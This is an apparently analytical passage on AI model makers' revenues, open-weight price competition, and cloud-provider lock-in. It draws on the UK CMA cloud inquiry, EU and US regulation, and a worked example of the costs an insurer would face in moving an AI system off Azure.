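Model makers' sales are growing so fast that market-share figures soon go out of date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. By 31 October, Anthropic's alone was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion and calls the frontier a "two-horse race".

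Anthropic may not be as far ahead as these figures suggest. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic counts some sales before deducting its partners' share, which inflates its total relative to companies that deduct that share first. The two totals also leave out Google, Meta and xAI, so they don't give any company's share of the whole market.

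Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made its accounts much easier to examine. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $536 million after paying extra for computing power at short notice and recording a $2 billion expense for matching its employees' donations. Without donations and share-based pay, it would have made an operating profit of $2.5 billion, about 15% of revenue.

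The loss therefore does not show that Anthropic sells its models at cost. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, or 58% of its revenue. That includes computing for training and research, so serving customers must have cost less. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the previous quarter at about 44%. That is well above what a commodity seller could normally earn, but well below the 66% that Microsoft reports for its cloud business.

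OpenAI's finances looked much worse in 2025, its last full year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* quotes leaked accounts that show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. So even where OpenAI could charge high prices, much of the money went to Microsoft, although Nadella worries that model makers will take all the value.

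Both makers are also betting that they can keep charging well above cost. Anthropic had promised to spend $895 billion on infrastructure, about 11 times its yearly run rate, though it can spread the payments over many years. If leading models became commodities soon, it would struggle to pay.

### The open-weight discount

Open-weight models are the most likely to become commodities. By December 2025, 14 of them each had at least ten companies hosting them on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues calculate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores.

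Most customers still paid the higher price. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. The paper suggests that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, support or unfamiliar brands. In either case, customers do not see the models as interchangeable.

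Closed models lead open-weight ones by much more in spending than in usage. If closed models handled 75% of the tokens in December and open-weight ones cost 87% less per token, closed models received about 96% of the money. The true share was probably higher, because customers tend to use open-weight models for simpler work that needs only the cheapest open-weight models.

The leading closed-model makers' sales have grown at record speed since January 2025, although someone looking only at benchmark scores would have expected otherwise. Nicolas recalls that when DeepSeek released its R1 model that month, it ranked second among 105 models tracked by Epoch AI, at a fraction of its rivals' price. Investors reacted by selling shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which lost $589 billion in market value in a day.

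Cheap open-weight models still limit what other makers can charge for ordinary work. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model of this competition. In the model, customers who get little value from AI move to the cheap open alternative, and those who get the most value stay with the closed premium product. Its maker does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave. OpenAI's prices in 2026 followed this pattern closely, with a more expensive model at the top and a much cheaper Sol in the middle. But OpenAI may have cut Sol's price simply because the model became cheaper to run.

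### A split market

None of the four signs of a commodity appears clearly at the top of the market. Anthropic charges customers well above what it costs to serve them, and they rarely drop one leading maker when another releases a model. No company leads for long, but the lead mostly passes between the same few. At the bottom, many sellers offer models with similar abilities for a few cents per million tokens, and competition has removed most of the profit from selling what was a leading model two years earlier.

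Nadella's warning has some support, because two companies with a combined run rate of about $150 billion have kept their top prices high while the price of older abilities collapsed. But they are not yet earning the large, lasting profits his warning implies. Anthropic earns a moderate profit before unusual costs, and each company must spend heavily to keep up with the other. Customers keep most of the benefit, since those who can wait a year or two get the same abilities for very little.

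The sales figures don't show whether models absorb their customers' expertise, which is the other part of Nadella's warning. An insurance company that loses its advantage to a model looks the same in these data as one that uses the model to become more productive, because both buy more tokens.

The split also gives Microsoft less reason to want prices to fall further. It already has cheap models for much of Copilot's routine work, and it earns money by selling OpenAI's strongest models at full price.

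The split may not last. In a coding test by the software company Cognition, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol by default. If customers do the same, the expensive part of the market will shrink, even if no other company catches up with OpenAI.

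## What regulators have found about dependence on cloud providers

Sofi argues that if more models become cheap and interchangeable, much of the money customers could save would go to cloud companies instead. Nadella's remedy would then move market power from one group of sellers to another.

A model maker can't charge much more than its rivals if customers can easily replace its model. But every model has to run somewhere, and few companies can afford data centres on the scale required. Sofi puts Amazon Web Services (AWS) at about 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft at 21%, Google at 14% and Oracle at 4%.

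A learning loop also needs storage, tools for training models and software for running agents. Microsoft sells all of these through Azure and charges by use, so a company that follows Nadella's advice may buy more from Azure whichever model it picks. Although the company becomes freer to change models, each Azure service it builds on makes it more dependent on Azure, because leaving would mean rebuilding its data pipelines and retraining the people who run them.

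Sofi compares interchangeable models to factories and the cloud to the port that everyone's goods have to pass through. Waters (2026) raised a similar worry four days after Nadella's essay in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, suggesting that office software, developer tools and the systems that control employees' logins could become choke points too.

More spending on Azure doesn't necessarily mean much more profit for Microsoft, because a platform gains far less from cheap models if rival clouds can hold down its prices. Sofi's argument therefore depends on how hard it is for customers to leave a cloud provider, which regulators have studied for years.

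### The British cloud inquiry

The most detailed official evidence comes from Britain. In October 2023 Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated it for almost two years. The CMA held hearings, published working papers for comment and commissioned research among customers. *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* describes how the CMA asked large customers whether they had switched cloud providers or considered it, and what difficulties they met or expected.

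The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. In 2024, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking across Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%. In the separate market for tools to build and run applications, which a learning loop uses heavily, Microsoft had 20–30% and AWS 10–20%. Sofi's figures are lower for Microsoft and AWS but higher for Google, probably because they cover different countries or services.

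The CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns on their cloud services well above their cost of capital, which is the return investors require for the risk they take. Nadella fears that a few model makers will earn lasting profits of the kind the CMA found in his own industry.

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. That alone doesn't prove that they are stuck, because they may stay because they are satisfied. Customers told the CMA that they valued the providers' quality and innovation, but many also said that switching, or using several clouds, isn't currently worthwhile. Cloud services differ in their features and interfaces, so customers struggle to compare them or replace one with another. Customers' staff also often know only one provider's system.

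Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* had already found that cloud companies compete mainly for customers who are moving to the cloud for the first time. A company starting a learning loop from scratch therefore has more bargaining power than one whose records are already in Azure. It may get a good price, and should negotiate its right to leave before it builds anything.

The CMA rejected some complaints about the large providers. It found that discounts for customers who commit to a certain level of spending were not harming competition, because rivals could profitably match them. It reached a similar conclusion about free credits that providers give new customers, though it thought these might become harmful if they grew.

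### How much transfer fees matter

Cloud companies have traditionally charged egress fees when customers move data out. The CMA called these fees a key commercial barrier, especially for small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Hogg and Bulla (2026) disagree in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, citing a report for the European Commission which found that the one-time cost of transferring data was less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. They argue that customers spend much more on reconfiguring the data, running two systems during the move and paying twice for software.

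Both could be right, because the CMA was also considering customers who use two clouds at once. They may pay to move data every day, while a customer who leaves pays only once. The CMA adds that customers who face other barriers may not call the fees decisive, even if the fees influenced them.

Hogg and Bulla's point matters more for a learning loop. Ending the fees would help a company use a model on one cloud with data on another, but it would do little to reduce the work of moving the whole system.

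### AI in the 2025 findings

The CMA's findings on AI support Sofi less than its findings on switching do. In July 2025, the CMA concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers. It found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider and that selling access to models was still a relatively small part of the large providers' business.

The CMA also saw limited scope for demand for models to increase demand for other cloud services. The theory that Microsoft gains from cheap models because they complement its cloud services depends on this link. The CMA expected the link to strengthen, and its evidence predates the rapid growth of agents in 2026. But in 2025, Sofi's account still combined strong evidence about the cloud with a forecast about AI.

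### Microsoft's software licences

The CMA's most specific finding against Microsoft concerns older products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database, which companies run on rival clouds as well as on Azure. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for this software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers also can't transfer licences they already own to those two clouds.

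Suppose Azure sells a database licence for $100 and the computing to run it for another $100. Microsoft charges AWS $115 for the same licence. To match Azure's total of $200, AWS has to sell its computing for $85. If that computing costs AWS $80, its profit falls from $20 to $5, even though its data centres are just as efficient as Microsoft's.

In this example, AWS stays in business but competes less effectively, which economists call partial foreclosure. The CMA found that AWS's and Google's actual profit margins were consistent with partial foreclosure, but did not treat them as proof. Customers also used some of the products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds. The CMA attributed this at least partly to licensing, though some customers may prefer to buy everything from one company.

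This finding matters for AI because many companies use Microsoft's databases and office software to store the records that a learning loop needs. Switching to a different AI model doesn't affect what they pay for that software if they move it to another cloud.

### What the CMA has done since

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the CMA to set binding rules for them. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the board decided in March not to open a cloud investigation for the time being and to rely instead on changes the two companies had offered to make.

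Microsoft now gives UK customers 180 days, up from 60, to move data out without a fee. It also began to waive the fee for customers who leave a single Azure service rather than all of Azure. Hogg and Bulla criticise fee waivers elsewhere for their time limits and for requiring customers to leave the provider altogether. Customers who use two clouds at once now pay only what the transfers cost Microsoft.

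But the CMA saw no material progress on licensing, and in May it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that critics welcomed the investigation but were disappointed that the CMA had not pursued binding rules for the cloud. One campaign group argued that voluntary commitments tend to be vague and hard to enforce. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic".

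The CMA reviewed the companies' progress in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that they had dropped the fees for leaving and begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move systems between them. In November it sent developers a questionnaire on these subjects, due by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027, and Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) says that it may still open a full cloud investigation.

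On the day of the October review, the CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, databases and security tools. It wants to look early at the licences Microsoft sells to rival clouds and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

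The second of those subjects bears directly on Nadella's argument. A customer who can choose between Claude and GPT inside Copilot is still using Copilot. If the CMA required Microsoft to give rival assistants equal access to Office, customers could replace Copilot, the harness, as well as the model.

### Europe and the United States

The European Union has gone further than Britain by legislating on switching between cloud providers. Its Data Act, whose cloud rules took effect in September 2025, requires providers to help customers move and to remove technical and contractual obstacles. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for taking their data out when they switch. The three largest providers have waived these fees for departing customers since 2024, so for them the ban will mainly prevent a return to charging.

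Kirkwood points out that the Data Act doesn't address the bundling of cloud services with other software. The European Commission could address it under the Digital Markets Act, and has been investigating whether to apply that law to AWS and Azure. In April, Kirkwood expected that investigation to finish before the CMA's. Authorities in Brazil and Japan have also been examining Microsoft's cloud practices.

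In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the companies had been ordered to provide. The staff found that the model makers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the model makers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the model makers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

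The study suggests that even the leading model makers could become dependent on a cloud company. OpenAI has since gained the freedom to sell its products through any cloud.

The FTC also opened an investigation of Microsoft under the previous administration. Kirkwood writes that it covers licensing terms and whether the link between Microsoft's office software and its cloud locks customers in. This is much weaker evidence than the CMA's decision, because opening an investigation is not a finding.

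### Moving a learning loop off Azure

Suppose an insurance company has built its whole learning loop on Azure and wants to move to AWS. Copying its 200 terabytes of claims, letters and records of past work would cost $10,000 at an assumed fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, or nothing if the company qualifies for a waiver. The programs that collect, clean and search the data are harder to move, since they may rely on services that only Azure offers.

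The company's private tests consist of old claims, the correct decisions on them, and rules for scoring new answers. If the company stored them as ordinary files, it can use them on AWS almost unchanged.

The training environment is a practice version of the claims system in which a model can make mistakes safely. It is fairly easy to move if the company built it with Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs on many machines, which all the large clouds support. Otherwise engineers may have to rewrite it.

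Whether the company can take its tuned model to another cloud depends on who made the original. A tuned open-weight model is a file the company can copy. With 5 billion parameters at two bytes each, the file would be 10 gigabytes, and copying it would cost about 50 cents. The company usually can't take a tuned closed model, but it may be able to tune the same model again on AWS if the maker also sells it there. For an MAI model, it depends on whether Microsoft's licence lets the company run its tuned copy elsewhere.

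The agents' instructions are mostly text, but the company has to reconnect the agents to its files, email and other software. Microsoft and AWS have adopted shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other. The CMA thinks these standards may eventually make switching easier.

Access controls are probably the most delicate part. An agent that handles car claims, for instance, should see repair bills but not customers' medical records. The company has to define thousands of such permissions in AWS's system, where a mistake could stop an agent from working or expose private information.

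Changing the cloud therefore causes different problems from changing the model:

| Part of the loop | If the company changes its model | If the company leaves Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Data store | No change | Easy to copy, but the programs around it may need rebuilding |
| Private tests | No change | Easy to move |
| Training environment | Small adjustments | Easy or hard, depending on how many Azure services it uses |
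| Tuned model | Needs training again | Easy to copy if open-weight; otherwise depends on the seller |
| Agents | Need testing again | Need reconnecting and testing again |
| Access controls | Little change | Need translating and checking |

Nadella's swap test covers only the middle column.

To see how much this might matter, suppose the loop costs $3 million a year to run on Azure. The other amounts in this example are also invented:

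| Cost of moving | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | 200 terabytes at 5 cents per gigabyte | $10,000 |
| Running both systems | Four months | $1,000,000 |
| Rebuilding and testing | Ten engineers for six months, at $15,000 a month each | $900,000 |
| Staff training and duplicate licences | Fixed amount | $200,000 |
| Total | | $2,110,000 |

Waiving the transfer fee reduces the total by only 0.5%. To recover the other $2.1 million within three years, the company would have to save $700,000 a year, so AWS would have to be about 23% cheaper than Azure. Microsoft could therefore charge about 30% more than AWS without losing this customer.

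AI could reduce this advantage. The CMA expects coding agents to cut the engineering work of switching at least somewhat, and both Microsoft and AWS offer AI tools that help customers switch. If such tools halved the rebuilding work and the time spent running two systems, the move would cost $1.15 million, and AWS would need to be only about 13% cheaper.

The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a lobby group, told the CMA that AI and agents will also encourage companies that still run their own servers to move to the cloud sooner. If Microsoft's licences steer them to Azure, more companies will be locked in before regulators act.

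Sofi would also apply Nadella's advice to the cloud. A company can keep its data and tests in portable formats, limit its use of services that only one provider offers, and use a second cloud where practical. But no customer can make its provider easy to leave, so Sofi also wants regulation.

### Microsoft's replies

Microsoft rejects the claim that the cloud market lacks competition. Its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the market "intensely competitive" and points to large investments by Amazon, Google, Oracle and newer companies. It adds that Google, which had complained to the CMA about Microsoft, grew faster than Microsoft or Amazon in the last quarter of 2025.

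Google's growth is good evidence that the ranking of the leading cloud providers could change. It is weaker evidence that customers can switch providers, because a provider can grow quickly by winning new projects while nearly all existing ones stay where they are.

In February 2024, Microsoft set out eleven "AI Access Principles" for itself. It promised to let Azure customers export their data to another cloud and to let programs on any cloud use the models it hosts. An insurer could therefore keep its data and agents on AWS and still use a model on Azure. Microsoft also promised not to use non-public information from other developers' AI models on Azure to compete with those models. This promise matters more now that Microsoft sells its own models.

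Microsoft's promise about leaving covers data but not the programs, agents and permissions around it. Microsoft did not promise free transfers either. It said only that it would obey laws limiting what it could charge for them. The principles don't mention what Microsoft charges rival clouds to license Windows or SQL Server, and the CMA later saw no progress on that practice.

In the same document, Microsoft describes AI as a stack of layers, with chips near the bottom, then clouds, models and applications. It says that one company makes most AI chips and that the number of participants grows with each layer above. If so, there are fewer cloud companies than model makers, which supports Sofi's concern.

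Microsoft also disagrees with the CMA about its business software. According to Stanciuc, the company said in October that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with other companies' software. The CMA's final decision should show whether the evidence supports that claim.

### Several clouds or a few models

Nadella's remedy could still be worthwhile if powerful cloud providers do less harm than powerful model providers. The cloud market is no more concentrated than the AI model market, going by Sofi's market shares. The four named companies contribute 28² + 21² + 14² + 4² = 1,437 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. If every other provider is smaller than Oracle, the total can't exceed about 1,570. Du's figure for AI models was 2,086.

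The CMA's market shares indicate higher concentration. In basic computing, storage and networking, Microsoft, AWS and Google alone contribute between about 1,800 and 3,300 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Measured concentration therefore depends on which cloud services and countries are included.

New companies are also entering the market. Hogg and Bulla mention specialised AI clouds, known as neoclouds, as well as Meta and SpaceX, which have begun renting out computing power. These companies can give model makers more choice, but they are less useful to an insurer that needs databases, security and office software along with AI chips. The CMA found that customers care about a provider's range of services.

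The best argument for preferring powerful clouds to powerful model makers is that a cloud company can overcharge the insurer, perhaps by 30% as in the example above, but doesn't learn how to judge risks by storing the insurer's records. If a model maker learned this, the insurer could not regain its advantage by switching suppliers. Regulators also have more experience with high prices and restrictive licences than with the loss of expertise.

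This argument works best for a company that sells only computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell AI models and agents, so they could overcharge a customer for storage and also compete to absorb its expertise. The insurer would have to rely on its contract and on the provider keeping its cloud and AI businesses separate.
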